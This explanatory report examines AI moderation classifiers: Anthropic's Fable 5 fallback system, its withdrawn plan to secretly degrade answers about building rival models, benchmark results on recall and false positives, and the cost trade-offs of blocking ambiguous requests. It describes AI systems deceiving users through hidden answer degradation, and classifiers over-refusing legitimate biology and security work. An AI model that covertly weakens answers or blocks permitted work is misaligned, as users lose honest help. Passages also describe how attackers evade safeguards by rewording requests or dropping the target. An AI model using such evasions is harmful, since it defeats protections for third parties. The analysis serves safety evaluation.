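Users can turn off automatic switching in the settings, but the classifiers stay on. A flagged request then pauses the conversation, and the user can either edit the message and try Fable again or send it to a weaker model. This suits someone who would rather reword a question than accept an answer from Opus.

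#### Fallback on the API

Developers who use the API have to switch fallback on. They can let Anthropic choose the second model for each subject, or list up to three models themselves, which the system tries in order. If the second model is too busy, the request ends in a refusal.

After a fallback, later requests in the same conversation go straight to the second model for about an hour. To do this, Anthropic stores a hash, a short code calculated from the earlier conversation, instead of the text. This avoids repeated blocks, but one false alarm can affect every turn during that hour. The later replies name the model that wrote them but don't include the switch marker, because Fable never received those requests.

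If a classifier stops an answer while it is streaming to the user, the second model reads the partial text and continues from there. If the developer asked for the whole answer at once, the second model starts again without the partial text.

These details make it easy to make mistakes in a program that runs many agents. A refusal doesn't count as a technical error, so ordinary error monitoring won't detect it. The fallback setting also doesn't carry over to requests that an agent makes from inside its tools. A developer could test the main agent thoroughly and still have those requests return nothing whenever a classifier flags them.

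#### Who pays for a block

At Fable 5's launch prices, a million input tokens cost $10 and a million output tokens cost $50. If a developer sends 100,000 tokens and the biology classifier blocks the request before any output, the developer pays $1, whereas a block by the cybersecurity classifier at the same point is free. If either classifier stops the response after Fable has written 2,000 tokens, the developer pays $1.10.

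The answer from Opus costs extra. Opus also has to process the whole conversation from the start, because it can't use Fable's stored results. Anthropic gives a credit for the cost of this reprocessing, but Anthropic's *Fallback credit* notes that refusals by the small Claude Haiku 5.5 model don't earn one.

Anthropic charges for some blocked requests to make large-scale attacks on its safeguards more expensive. Someone who tries 10,000 wordings to get past the biology classifier has to pay for each one. Anthropic's help page says the company chose the categories it charges for because they have low false positive "rates", but its developer guide refers to low "volumes".

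A low volume of false positives could mean that few people work in the field. If only 200 researchers use Fable for one kind of biology, the classifier could flag half their harmless requests and still produce few false positives overall. Anthropic also intends to divert much dual-use biology, so it may not count those flags as mistakes. A biologist could therefore pay for many blocked requests even if Anthropic's claim is correct.

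### Cost and risk rules in one router

Companies that use models from several suppliers can write their own routing rules. *vLLM Semantic Router* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes open-source software of the same name for doing this. The software checks each request for up to thirteen kinds of signal, including its subject, its difficulty, the user's permissions, personal data and signs of a jailbreak. The operator combines these signals into rules with "and", "or" and "not".

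A hospital could use one rule to keep any request with patient data on its own computers and another to send easy questions to the cheapest model. Both rules would apply to an easy question that includes patient data. The operator can rank the rules so that the privacy rule always wins, or have the router follow the rule whose signals have the highest confidence scores. The second option is riskier here, because a question might score higher for being easy than for including patient data, and the router could then send that data off the hospital's computers.

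Simple checks, such as a keyword search, take less than a millisecond. Checks that need a neural network take 10 to 120 milliseconds, and the router runs only the checks that its rules use. A company that installed a router to save money can therefore add a risk rule without slowing the router down much.

### The dispute over hidden degradation

The system card for Fable 5, which Willison quoted, listed three possible ways of secretly weakening answers about the development of rival models. Anthropic could alter the prompt before it reached the model, add sets of numbers called steering vectors to the model's activations to shift its behaviour, or fine-tune only a small number of the model's weights.

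#### Anthropic's reasons

Anthropic had separate reasons for restricting this work and for hiding the restriction. Its terms already banned customers from using Claude to build competing models, and it argued that a technical safeguard would avoid helping those most willing to break the ban. It also cited national security. In *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), a spokesperson said that the United States and its allies have an advantage in advanced chips and the software that runs on them. Anthropic did not want Claude to help adversaries improve their own chips, for example.

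Anthropic kept the safeguard hidden to save time. "Visible safeguards can be probed," it told developers in a statement, so they have to be robust, which takes longer. A user who gets a notice with every block can keep changing the wording until the notice stops appearing. Without a notice, the user can't easily tell which wording worked. Anthropic could therefore aim a hidden safeguard at a narrow set of requests and release it quickly, with very few false positives.

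That argument holds for attackers, but hiding the safeguard also keeps the same information from everyone else. A researcher whose training code ran badly would not know whether the idea was wrong, the model had made an ordinary mistake or Anthropic had weakened the answer. Researchers also couldn't report false positives, so Anthropic would lose one of its main ways of finding them. The claim of very few false positives would then depend almost entirely on the company's own tests.

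#### The criticism

The backlash began within hours of the launch on June 9. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on technology policy, called the plan "secret sabotage" (Goldman, 2026, *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*). Ball argued that the plan strengthened the case of people who think AI companies exaggerate safety risks to justify monopolies. Some AI safety experts who usually agree with Anthropic also criticised it.

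Jeremy Howard, co-founder of the research group fast.ai, objected to the restriction as well as the secrecy, because Anthropic could still use its best model to build better ones while hindering everyone else. Progress at the frontier would continue, and power would become more concentrated. Howard proposed instead that the leading laboratory give up using its top model for frontier research and let others use it. This would slow the leader but help its rivals catch up, and they might be less careful.

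Behnam Neyshabur, who used to co-lead Anthropic's work on an AI scientist, worried that someone researching cancer or Alzheimer's disease might ask for help with the machine-learning part of a project and get a deliberately poor answer. Anthropic said the restrictions didn't affect the vast majority of machine-learning work. But with hidden degradation, researchers would have had no way to check whether their own requests were affected.

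Others accepted the restriction and objected only to the secrecy. *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, a commentary posted on the forum LessWrong, considers it legitimate for Anthropic to keep competitors from using Fable to build frontier models, even if the company's motives are partly commercial. But it calls the hidden version of the restriction a serious mistake.

#### The reversal

On June 10, the day after the launch, Anthropic apologised, said it had made "the wrong tradeoff", and promised that flagged requests would visibly fall back to Opus 4.8 from that week. The API would return a reason when it refused a request. Anthropic kept the restriction itself, which left Howard's main objection unanswered.

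Anthropic warned that making the safeguard visible would cause more false positives, at least for a while. A visible safeguard is easier to work around, so the classifier has to catch more of the wordings an attacker might try next, some of which also appear in honest requests. More people would get an unnecessarily worse answer, but they would know it and could switch to another company's model.

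The increase may not have lasted. By September, Anthropic was listing this classifier among those with the fewest false positives, although that ranking doesn't show how many errors it made over the summer. One developer who replied to Anthropic's statement valued the change to visible fallbacks because it lets people who test models separate Fable's answers from Opus's. They couldn't do this when the model's name stayed the same and only its effort changed.

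### Contesting a flag

A visible notice lets users contest a flag. In Claude Code, they can report a mistaken flag with the "/feedback" command, and in the Claude apps they can click thumbs-down on the fallback. API customers can file an appeal form. OpenAI has similar buttons and commands. If its systems repeatedly block clearly harmless work, it asks users to send its support staff the exact notice, the model, the time and a short description of the task, with sensitive details removed.

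Most of these reports help future users more than the person who sends them. Both companies use them to tune their classifiers, and giving a thumbs-down at OpenAI doesn't immediately lift the extra checks on an account. Someone who needs an answer right away usually has to reword the request, accept another model or apply for verified access.

In an example from OpenAI, GPT-5.5 declined to write a demonstration of a published security flaw, and the notice suggested that the user rephrase the request or apply for authorised access. OpenAI's help page recommends leaving out unnecessary exploit details and focusing on a defensive outcome, but warns that new wording doesn't change whether a request is allowed.

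This is reasonable advice for a defender who included more detail than the task required, but it is also what an attacker would try first. If the classifier lets a request through because the user added the word "defensive", the provider learns very little about what the user plans to do. Removing the exploit details is more useful because it makes the answer less likely to help an attacker, whoever asked for it.

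Appeals matter more when a provider has limited a customer's access, because rewording a request can't restore it. Such a limit on OpenAI's API lasts seven days, and customers who think it is a mistake can ask support to lift it sooner, according to OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks*. The page gives no deadline for a reply, so the limit could expire before a customer wins the appeal.

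## What classifiers detect reliably

A reliable classifier flags most of the harmful content it receives and very little of the harmless content. It has to do this on the traffic it will handle in deployment, in every language its users write, and even after the provider updates the model or users change how they phrase things. Most published tests measure only recall and false positives, usually on material that researchers collected for testing.

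Recall should be judged together with the false positive rate, because systems that detect similar shares of harmful prompts can differ widely in how many harmless ones they flag. *BELLS-O* (Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia, 2026) compared 24 moderation systems on 1,100 harmful and 300 harmless prompts. None of the three researchers works for a company that sells such systems. Lakera Guard, a commercial filter, detected 89.6 percent of the harmful prompts, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard-20b detected 89.0 percent. But Lakera Guard also flagged 20.3 percent of the harmless prompts, while gpt-oss-safeguard-20b flagged none. Those prompts were all clearly harmless, so a public chatbot using Lakera Guard at this setting would block about one ordinary message in five. With only 300 harmless prompts in the test, a system that flagged none could still have a false positive rate of up to 1.3 percent,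 given the researchers' margin of error.

### Known abuse images

Providers can find many images of child sexual abuse without a classifier. They compare every upload with a library of digital fingerprints, called hashes, of images that people have already identified as abuse. OpenAI's *Combating online child sexual exploitation abuse* describes using hashes from the company's child safety team and from Thorn, a nonprofit that develops child protection software.

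Software could make a very simple fingerprint of a picture by shrinking it to an 8 by 8 grid of grey squares, then writing a 1 for each square brighter than the average and a 0 for each darker one. The result is a 64-digit code. Saving the picture again at a lower quality might change 3 of those digits, whereas an unrelated picture would differ in about 32. If the system counts two codes as a match when they differ in 10 digits or fewer, it will recognise the copy and ignore the unrelated picture. Commercial tools return a similar measure of difference with each match, as Hive's *CSAM Detection* explains (CSAM stands for child sexual abuse material).

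A classifier estimates what a picture shows, while fingerprint matching only checks whether the picture is nearly identical to one that a person has already judged abusive. Adding a newly identified image to the fingerprint library doesn't require training a model.

Matching still produces errors. If someone adds a harmless picture to the library by mistake, the system will flag every copy of it. Unrelated pictures can also match by chance, and the risk grows with the size of the library. Two random 64-bit codes differ in 10 bits or fewer about once in 100 million comparisons, so with a million fingerprints in the library, about 1 in 100 harmless uploads would match something. Allowing only 5 differences would cut this to about 1 in 2 million, but the system would miss more altered copies. Real fingerprints are more elaborate and real pictures aren't random, so these figures only illustrate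 the trade-off.

The bigger limitation of fingerprint matching is that a new image has no fingerprint in the library. ROOST's *More Ways to Protect Children with Coop and a Milestone for Transparency* (2026) notes that sextortion and generative AI keep producing new material, which only a classifier can detect.

### New abuse images

Tech Policy Press' *Why AI Model Cards Are an Urgent Necessity for Child Safety* reports that fewer than five classifiers for new child sexual abuse images are on the market. Until recently, companies had little information about how well any of them worked. Outsiders can't easily assemble a test set because the images are illegal to possess.

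On November 16, 2026, OpenAI (2026) released a classifier for these images with a model card, a document that describes how a developer built and tested a model. ROOST calls the card the first for a classifier of this kind. The National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, the US nonprofit that receives reports of such material, helped OpenAI train and test the classifier on images from past cases.

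Detection rates varied widely by race. Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues (2026), in *OpenAI’s Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety*, report that the main signal detected 61.3 percent of abuse images tagged as Black, compared with 84.5 to 90.3 percent for the other racial groups. If real cases resemble the test set, an abuse image of a Black child is 2.5 to 4 times as likely to go undetected as one of a child from another group.

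The cause is unclear. Rodriguez and colleagues point out that OpenAI depends on data from other organisations, and that US racial categories are a poor measure of how people look. They also note that other developers of these classifiers don't publish model cards, so nobody can tell whether theirs perform better. According to ROOST, the card also reports weaker performance on images of the youngest children, and OpenAI has not yet tested the classifier on video.

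OpenAI also compared the classifier with its existing tool on user-uploaded images. It estimated that the new classifier would flag 48 percent fewer images and find roughly the same number of abusive ones, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Releases Free CSAM Detection Tool and ChatGPT Warnings* (2026). Going from 100 flags to 52 with the same number of correct ones raises precision by a factor of 1.9, which fits OpenAI's statement that images flagged by the new classifier were about twice as likely to contain abuse. The comparison doesn't give either tool's recall, because both may have missed some of the same images.

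Three companies tested the classifier before its release, and each reported a different kind of figure. Reviewers at fal, which hosts image and video generation models, confirmed 72 percent of the classifier's high-confidence flags as new abuse material, a measure of precision at a high threshold. SafetyKit, which sells automated content review, found that the classifier detected 90 percent of cases involving drawings or animations that sexualise children, a measure of recall for one type of image. At invideo AI, one flagged case in four led to a ban, but this rate measures neither precision nor recall, since a company may have its own standard of proof for closing an account.

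At 72 percent precision, more than a quarter of even the high-confidence flags are unconfirmed. A false accusation of this kind could be devastating, so it matters that OpenAI gives the classifier only to organisations that can review and report flagged images.

### Clearly harmful text

For text, *BELLS-O* tested 24 systems on the same prompts, which allows a comparison across types of harm. Each category had 100 harmful prompts. The table gives the systems' median and highest recall, and the result for OpenAI's Moderation API.

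| Category of prompt | Median | Highest | OpenAI Moderation API |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | 97.2% | 100% | 88.0% |
| Cyberattacks | 96.5% | 100% | 90.0% |
| Physical harm | 96.2% | 98.0% | 95.0% |
| Sexual content | 93.0% | 100% | 68.0% |
| Privacy violations | 85.0% | 98.2% | 46.2% |
| Self-harm | 84.3% | 96.2% | 87.4% |
| Hate speech | 80.3% | 91.0% | 76.0% |

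With only 100 prompts in each category, differences of a few points could be due to chance. For example, the 95 percent interval for a recall of 91 percent runs from 84 to 95 percent.

Qwen3Guard-Gen-8B, an open-weight classifier, performed best overall, detecting 94.9 percent of the harmful prompts and flagging none of the harmless ones. Google's ShieldGemma-2B performed worst, detecting 18.3 percent. A developer's choice of product therefore matters much more than any difference between categories.

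Specialised classifiers did about as well as the best general language models and typically answered about five times faster. Some of the general models tested, such as GPT-5.2, are no longer current, so newer ones may do better.

#### Sexual content and gore

Explicit sexual text is among the easier things to detect. In OpenAI's own September 2024 test, the Moderation API's area under the precision-recall curve was 0.950 for sexual content, the highest of its 13 categories. It was 0.875 for violence and 0.822 for graphic violence.

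The API's recall of 68 percent in *BELLS-O* seems to contradict that high score for sexual content. The results may differ because *BELLS-O* tested requests, while OpenAI's category covers content "meant to arouse sexual excitement". A bland request for an explicit story could count as harmful in the test without itself being arousing. The API may also rank such prompts above harmless ones but still score them below its default threshold.

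These scores cover only text, although the API also checks images for sexual and violent content. OpenAI published no accuracy figures for images alongside them, so a developer who wants to filter gory photographs has to test the API on their own examples.

#### Threats, slurs and implied hate

*Lost in Moderation* (Hartmann, Oueslati et al., 2025), the largest independent audit of commercial moderation services, found that they detect open hate much better than implied hate. The audit sent more than five million queries to five services in 2024. Each cell in the table gives the share of hateful texts that the service missed, followed by the share of other texts that it wrongly flagged.

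| Service | Long comments, open hate | Short posts, open hate | Implied hate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon Comprehend | 8.1% / 7.5% | 20.0% / 44.2% | 51.9% / 7.2% |
| Perspective API | 20.9% / 3.3% | 20.6% / 42.3% | 75.4% / 1.2% |
| OpenAI Moderation API | 25.6% / 17.1% | 8.9% / 41.1% | about 54% / 5.6% |
| Microsoft Azure Content Moderator | 28.1% / 20.4% | 10.3% / 61.2% | 63.9% / 16.4% |
| Google Natural Language API | 1.8% / 58.4% | 4.0% / 76.8% | 35.5% / 39.1% |

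The three columns come from the datasets Civil Comments, HateXplain and ToxiGen. The paper's figure for OpenAI's miss rate on ToxiGen is 33.2 percent, which is inconsistent with the accuracy and false positive rate in the same row. The table here instead uses about 54 percent, calculated from those two numbers.

Amazon's service did well on long comments, with false positive and false negative rates of around 8 percent. On short posts, the services caught most of the hate but wrongly flagged at least 41 percent of the non-hateful posts. Software can easily find slurs, but many of the wrongly flagged posts probably used the same vocabulary as hateful ones without being hateful.

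Implied hate contains no slur for a classifier to detect. One sentence in the ToxiGen dataset links the amount of melanin in a person's skin to their worth without naming a race or using an insult, yet its meaning is obvious to most readers. Four of the five services missed more than half of the dataset's hateful texts. Google's missed fewer, but it also flagged 39 percent of the harmless texts, so it was probably reacting to the mention of certain groups. In a subset of 400 texts about Jewish people, half of them hateful, it flagged 385.

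A language model wrote some of ToxiGen, which might make it unusual. On a dataset of real posts with implied stereotypes, the services missed 22 to 55 percent, which is better than on ToxiGen but still poor.

Some of these misses came from the threshold. The researchers also measured how well each service ranks hateful texts above harmless ones, regardless of threshold. A perfect ranking scores 100 percent and a random one 50 percent. Perspective scored 82.9 percent on ToxiGen, even though it missed three quarters of the hateful texts at the audit's threshold. A lower threshold would have caught more of them but also flagged some harmless texts.

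The audited products are also dated. OpenAI replaced its model the month after the tests ended, and the Perspective and Microsoft services are closing. The problem persists in the newer systems in *BELLS-O*, which had their lowest median recall on hate speech among the categories in the first table.

There is less evidence on how reliably classifiers detect direct threats. OpenAI's classifier scored 0.637 on threatening harassment, the lowest of the 13 categories, and 0.711 on hateful threats. These scores fall when a category is rare in the test data, so they may exaggerate how hard threats are to detect. A text also has to be both harassing and violent to count as threatening harassment, so the classifier can be wrong about either one.

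#### Self-harm

Some general language models detected harmful replies about self-harm much better than they detected the prompts. GPT-5.2 flagged 66.6 percent of the self-harm prompts in *BELLS-O* and 95.2 percent of the replies. Claude Haiku 4.5 flagged 38.2 percent of the prompts and 89.0 percent of the replies.

This may be partly a matter of definition. Waibl and colleagues gave all the general models the same instruction to judge whether content was harmful. A model could detect suicidal thoughts in a message and still judge that the message isn't a harmful request. A provider that wants to show the person a crisis line instead needs to know whether the message suggests that its author is in danger. OpenAI's API has a separate category for statements of intent, which scored 0.826 on OpenAI's test, compared with only 0.673 for self-harm instructions.

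Indirect wording makes detection harder. In one *BELLS-O* example, the original prompt openly mentioned a planned overdose. The researchers had a model paraphrase it, and the new version asked about medicine and sleep without mentioning an overdose or a plan. People in distress may also write this way, and their messages could be even less explicit.

#### Technical requests

Classifiers seem to detect harmful technical requests best, with median recall of around 97 percent for both weapons and cyberattacks. But Waibl and colleagues deliberately left out borderline prompts. A request for ransomware that can encrypt a hospital's records is explicitly harmful, so almost any competent system should flag it.

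OpenAI measured its 80.6 percent recall in cybersecurity on deliberately difficult cases. The gap of about 16 points between the two tests suggests that recall on obvious requests is a poor guide to recall on ambiguous ones, though the tests used different systems, so the gap doesn't precisely measure the effect of ambiguity. In biology, where OpenAI's recall was 94.8 percent, the gap was much smaller.

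Attackers also disguise their requests, but *BELLS-O* doesn't include disguised requests in its moderation test. The best evidence on them comes from Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers++, which held up well against paid testers but covers only a narrow range of subjects.

#### Personal data

Software can find some personal data by its format. For example, a payment card number ends in a digit calculated from the others. Only about 1 in 10 random numbers has the correct last digit, so checking it rules out most order numbers and tracking codes of the same length. Names and addresses have no such check, and many names are also ordinary words.

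The privacy prompts in *BELLS-O* measure whether a system recognises a request that would violate someone's privacy. Results varied more than for weapons or cyberattacks, and several well-known products missed about half of the prompts. OpenAI's Moderation API has no privacy category, which probably explains its recall of 46.2 percent. Claude Sonnet 4.6 has no fixed list of categories and did only slightly better, at 48.6 percent.

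A format check can show that a message contains a phone number, but not whether the number belongs to a plumber who advertises it or a woman hiding from her former husband. The best systems' scores of up to 98.2 percent therefore depend on prompts that make the violation obvious.

### Other languages

A classifier that works well in English can have high overall recall even if it performs poorly in other languages. Suppose 95 percent of a service's harmful messages are in English, and its classifier detects 92 percent of those. If it detects only 52 percent of the rest, its overall recall is still 90 percent.

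OpenAI says its 2024 moderation model improved accuracy across 40 languages. According to a forum announcement, *Upgrading the Moderation API with a new multimodal moderation model*, it performs better in nine other widely spoken languages, including Spanish, Chinese and Vietnamese, than the old model did in English. Because this is a comparison with an older model, a developer can't tell from it how many harmful messages in Vietnamese the new one misses.

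OpenAI tested gpt-oss-safeguard's multilingual performance with MMMLU, a set of general-knowledge questions that professionals had translated into 14 languages. The models answered the questions in an ordinary chat. OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) reports the results and warns that they don't directly measure how well the models classify content.

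| Language | Larger model, high reasoning effort | Smaller model, high effort | Smaller model, low effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 85.3% | 81.9% | 78.5% |
| Swahili | 72.7% | 63.5% | 55.5% |
| Yoruba | 60.2% | 52.6% | 46.0% |
| Average of 14 languages | 80.9% | 76.8% | 72.2% |

The questions are multiple choice with four options, so guessing would score about 25 percent. A model that understands less of a Yoruba question will probably also misjudge more Yoruba messages, but these scores are not enough to calculate a false negative rate. A provider that screens a lot of traffic has a reason to use the small model at low effort (last column), where the gap between Spanish and Yoruba is more than 32 points.

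### Stability over time

Hartmann and colleagues ran two of their three experiments in spring 2024 and repeated them that summer with consistent results, which is some evidence that commercial services don't change much from month to month. But providers do replace their models over longer periods, and several of the audited services didn't disclose which version they were running.

OpenAI designed its 2024 moderation scores to represent the probability that content violates its policy, partly so that developers could keep their thresholds when it releases a new model. This should help if the policy stays the same, but it can't help with new slang or a new kind of scam, which developers will notice only if they keep labelling samples of recent traffic.

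### Why test scores overstate performance

Test sets often leave out content that people disagree about. For their overall results on Civil Comments and ToxiGen, Hartmann and colleagues kept only texts that every annotator had labelled the same way, which gives clean labels but removes many hard cases. Suppose a classifier is right about 95 percent of clear messages and 65 percent of disputed ones. If 30 percent of real messages are disputed, its accuracy falls from 95 percent in a test of clear messages to 86 percent in use. Even the 65 percent figure is debatable, because people disagree about the right labels for those messages.

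Test data can also leak into training. Public datasets stay online for years, and a developer may train on them without realising it. *BELLS-O* found a subtler version of this problem. In its first run, a small model from Mistral scored about 97 percent and beat every other system by a wide margin. An uncensored Mistral model had written the artificial test prompts, and the researchers suspected that the small model was detecting traces of that model's style. After they had the prompts paraphrased, the small model's score fell to 94 percent, and no other system's score changed much.

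Test sets also usually contain an unrealistic proportion of harmful content. In *BELLS-O*, 79 percent of the prompts were harmful. OpenAI's Moderation API detected 74.1 percent of those and wrongly flagged 2.3 percent of the harmless ones, for a precision of 99 percent. With the same error rates and 100 harmful messages in a million, its precision would be about 0.3 percent. Real harmless messages may be easier or harder to classify than the 300 in the test, but precision would still fall sharply.

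The last problem is that each benchmark has its own policy on what counts as harmful. Qwen3Guard can label content "controversial". Using the same judgments from the 8-billion-parameter version, Waibl and colleagues found that it detected 94.9 percent of harmful prompts when they counted that label as harmful and 82.3 percent when they didn't.

*Iris Content Guard* (2026), which introduces a new moderation model, shows how much results depend on the dataset. It reports three performance metrics for each model on six public benchmarks. On the first metric, gpt-oss-safeguard-120b ranged from 0.611 to 0.920 across the benchmarks. The smaller safeguard model had higher averages than the larger one on all three metrics, the reverse of OpenAI's result on its own policies, and three general models outperformed both safeguard models.

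Some benchmarks also reward systems for flagging too much. *Omni-UBench* (2026), which tests models that handle several types of media, combines safety with separate scores for utility and reliability because indiscriminate flagging can produce a high safety score. The best specialised model, OmniGuard-7B, scored 86.0 overall but only 67.1 on safety, where a general model scored 87.2. A buyer who compared only overall scores or only safety scores could easily choose the wrong product.

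### From most to least reliable

The ranking below is approximate because the tests used different data and measures. Fingerprint matching ranks first because of how the method works, not because of a measured error rate.

| Content | Evidence | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Known abuse images | A match with an image that a person has already identified | New or heavily altered images |
| Technical requests with an obvious harmful purpose | Median recall of about 97% | Recall of 80.6% on OpenAI's hard cybersecurity cases |
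| Explicit sexual text | Median recall of 93%; score of 0.950 on OpenAI's test | Large differences between products |
| New abuse images | Recall of 84.5–90.3% for most racial groups | Recall of 61.3% for images tagged as Black |
| Requests that violate privacy | Median recall of 85% | Several major products miss about half |
| Self-harm statements | Median recall of 84% | Indirect wording; unclear what counts as harmful |
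| Open hate and slurs | Amazon missed 8.1% of long comments and wrongly flagged 7.5% | At least 41% of other short posts wrongly flagged |
| Implied hate | Four of five services missed more than half in one dataset | No distinctive words to detect |

Detection tends to work best when the content itself is the harm. A known abuse image is illegal to possess in most countries, so a system doesn't need to find out who sent it or why. New abuse images are a partial exception because a classifier has to recognise the harm in the picture. OpenAI's classifier recognises it much less often for some children than for others.

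Technical requests rank high only because the test prompts made their purpose obvious. Someone who wants ransomware to attack a hospital can leave out the target and ask for a program that encrypts every file in a folder, which a backup tool also does.

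## Intent: the same request from different people

Someone writing a backup tool and someone writing ransomware can send a model the same request. They differ in intent, meaning what each plans to do with the answer, but a classifier usually has only the text they wrote as evidence.

A fact about intent can fail to affect a decision because it is missing from the classifier's input, because the classifier ignores it, or because it can't be verified. Suppose a hospital hires a security tester, gives her written permission to attack its appointment system, and she asks a model for an exploit. If she doesn't mention the permission, the classifier can't use it, however well it is trained. If she pastes in the hospital's letter and her request gets the same score as before, the classifier has ignored the letter. If the letter lowers the score, she gets her exploit, but so does a criminal who types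 a similar letter, because nothing in the conversation shows which letter is real.

These failures need different remedies. If a fact is absent, the provider can ask the user for it. If the classifier ignores a fact, the provider can retrain the classifier or rewrite the policy to mention the fact. If a fact can't be verified, the provider needs evidence from outside the conversation, such as a check on who is asking.

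A developer can test whether a classifier ignores the letter by scoring the request with and without it. A large difference isn't necessarily good, because a classifier that is influenced by such letters will also be influenced by forged ones.

### The identical-input argument

Some mistakes about intent are unavoidable, however good the classifier is. The argument for this has two premises:

1. A classifier's output depends only on its input.
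2. People with opposite purposes can send the same input.

It follows that the classifier has to treat those people alike, so it will be wrong about some of them.

The size of the unavoidable error depends on how many of the people who send a particular request are malicious. Call that fraction $q$. A classifier that allows the request every time is wrong in a fraction $q$ of cases, and one that always blocks it is wrong in $1-q$. Blocking at random doesn't help. If the system blocks a share $x$ of these requests, its error rate is

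$$x(1-q) + (1-x)q$$

which always lies between $q$ and $1-q$. No rule can therefore err in fewer cases than the smaller of the two. If 1 in 1,000 of these people is malicious, the best possible record is one error in 1,000, and the way to achieve it is to allow everything.

The rule with the fewest errors may not do the least damage. To minimize expected damage, the provider should block when $q$ is above $B/(B+H)$, where $B$ is the damage from a needless block and $H$ is the damage from a harmful answer.

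Suppose a harmful answer is 10,000 times as bad as a needless block. The cutoff is then 1 in 10,001, and a request with $q$ at 1 in 1,000 is well above it. Over 1,000 such requests, answering them all does 10,000 units of harm and blocking them all does 999. The provider should block, even though 999 of the 1,000 people it blocks are innocent.

A flawless reader of the same text would have made the same decision, though those 999 people may well think the classifier is bad at its job. They would have a better case for disputing the numbers behind the decision. If a harmful answer were only 500 times as bad as a needless block, the cutoff would be 1 in 501 and the provider should answer. Nobody can measure these quantities well, least of all $q$, since a provider rarely learns what people did with the answers they got.

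The calculation also adds up the losses of the 999 as if they fell on one person who benefits from the policy, when in practice the same biologists and security workers bear them repeatedly.

### Vaccines, venom and software flaws

Biology has many requests that fit the second premise. Anthropic gives the example of live vaccines, whose developers have to grow the pathogen the vaccine protects against. It also cites captopril, a drug for high blood pressure that scientists developed by isolating toxic components of snake venom that make blood pressure crash. A question about keeping a pathogen alive in the laboratory could therefore come from a vaccine project or a weapons project. The projects differ later, when the vaccine developer weakens the pathogen, but a classifier judging the early question doesn't have that evidence.

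Anthropic cites a 2026 assessment by US intelligence agencies as evidence that some actors would exploit this overlap. The assessment concluded that several states probably maintain offensive biological and chemical weapons programmes. Such a programme would employ trained scientists, and many of their questions would be ordinary research questions that need no disguise.

In the cost rule, $q$ is tiny for professional biology but $H$ is enormous. This is roughly Anthropic's argument for blocking almost all biology when Fable 5 launched, and for keeping research questions blocked after the August update.

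Requests about software flaws are harder to judge, because a defender and an attacker who ask where a flaw is want the same answer. When Anthropic redeployed Fable 5, it described requests to find vulnerabilities as ambiguous, because they could be defensive, and requests to build a chain of exploits as clearly harmful. Its classifiers blocked both. Blocking a defender's request can leave the flaw open for someone else to exploit.

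That possibility can reverse the decision. In the earlier example, a needless block does 1 unit of harm and a harmful answer does 10,000. If 1 in every 500 blocked defenders later suffers an attack that the answer would have prevented, and that attack also does 10,000 units of harm, the average harm from a needless block rises from 1 unit to 21. The cutoff then rises from 1 in 10,001 to about 1 in 477. A request with $q$ at 1 in 1,000 now falls below the cutoff, so the provider should answer it, even though nothing about the attackers has changed. This result depends on a guess about how often a blocked question leads to a successful attack.

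### What a stated purpose is worth

The first premise is hard to dispute, because a classifier's output depends on its input even when the provider adds more, such as information about the account. The second premise is true of some requests but not of many others, because plenty of people who want to do harm say so.

*From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025), an OpenAI study of how models should answer requests, used a reasoning model to label about 9,000 real ChatGPT prompts on sensitive subjects as benign, dual-use or malicious. A prompt counted as malicious if it stated or strongly implied a harmful purpose. There were enough malicious prompts to report separate results for them, so the identical-input argument doesn't cover all harmful traffic.

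Catching careless attackers also changes how the provider should treat everyone else. Suppose 1 in 1,000 requests on some subject is malicious, and four in five of those contain wording that no honest person would use. Once the classifier blocks those requests, only about 1 in 5,000 of the rest is malicious. If a harmful answer is 2,000 times as bad as a needless block, the provider should have blocked every request on the subject before, but should now let the rest through. This calculation could understate the harm of letting them through, because the remaining attackers are the careful ones, who may be more dangerous than average.

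A user's stated purpose is also evidence, but its value depends on how much more often honest users state it than malicious ones do. Suppose 60 percent of honest users and 50 percent of malicious ones mention a professional reason. Among those who do, the malicious share falls from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 1,200, which would hardly ever change a decision. To bring it below the cutoff of 1 in 10,001, honest users would have to be about ten times as likely as malicious ones to mention such a reason. A phrase might meet that standard for a while, but attackers can type it too once they notice that it works.

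An admission of bad intent is much stronger evidence than a claim of good intent, because an attacker gains by claiming a good purpose and loses by admitting a bad one. In an invented example, 1 in 1,000 requests is malicious, and 1 in 10 of those says that the user wants to hurt someone. If only 1 in 100,000 harmless requests contains such a statement, as a joke or a line of fiction, about 91 percent of the requests that contain it are malicious. A classifier can reasonably take a threat seriously while giving little weight to a reassurance.

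Unlike a classifier, the main model can ask the user a question. Asking "What is this for?" produces another claim that nobody can check, but a more specific question may work better. For example, the model could ask the security tester which systems the hospital has put off limits, and someone who is bluffing might give a vague or inconsistent answer. A well-prepared attacker could still invent a good one. One disadvantage of putting a classifier in front of the model is that it can block the prompt before the model has a chance to ask.

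### When wording stands in for intent

A model that infers intent from a request can react to its style instead. Yuan and colleagues show this with two prompts about igniting a pyrogen, a material common in fireworks, from a distance. Both ask for the same electrical specifications, but one reads like an engineering exercise and the other begins "Tell me how to light a pyrogen at a distance". OpenAI's o3, which had learned in training either to comply or to refuse, answered the first with full calculations and the second with a one-line refusal.

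The researchers call the second prompt slightly more explicitly malicious, but neither prompt states a purpose, and the second is only worded more plainly. A hobbyist might well write the plain version, and someone with the training to build a bomb could easily write the technical one. Guessing at intent may have been worse in this case than not guessing, since the model gave the information to whoever sounded more expert. The researchers chose this single pair to illustrate a problem, so it doesn't show how often the problem occurs.

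o3 answers questions, whereas a moderation classifier only scores them, and a classifier might have treated the two prompts alike. The reasoning model that sorted the 9,000 prompts is closer to a classifier, because it read only the prompt and returned a label. Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that it leaned towards suspicion and labelled some arguably dual-use prompts as malicious. They give "exploit this buffer overflow" as an example of a request whose intent is a matter of opinion. A buffer overflow is a common kind of software flaw, and exploiting one is a standard exercise in security courses.

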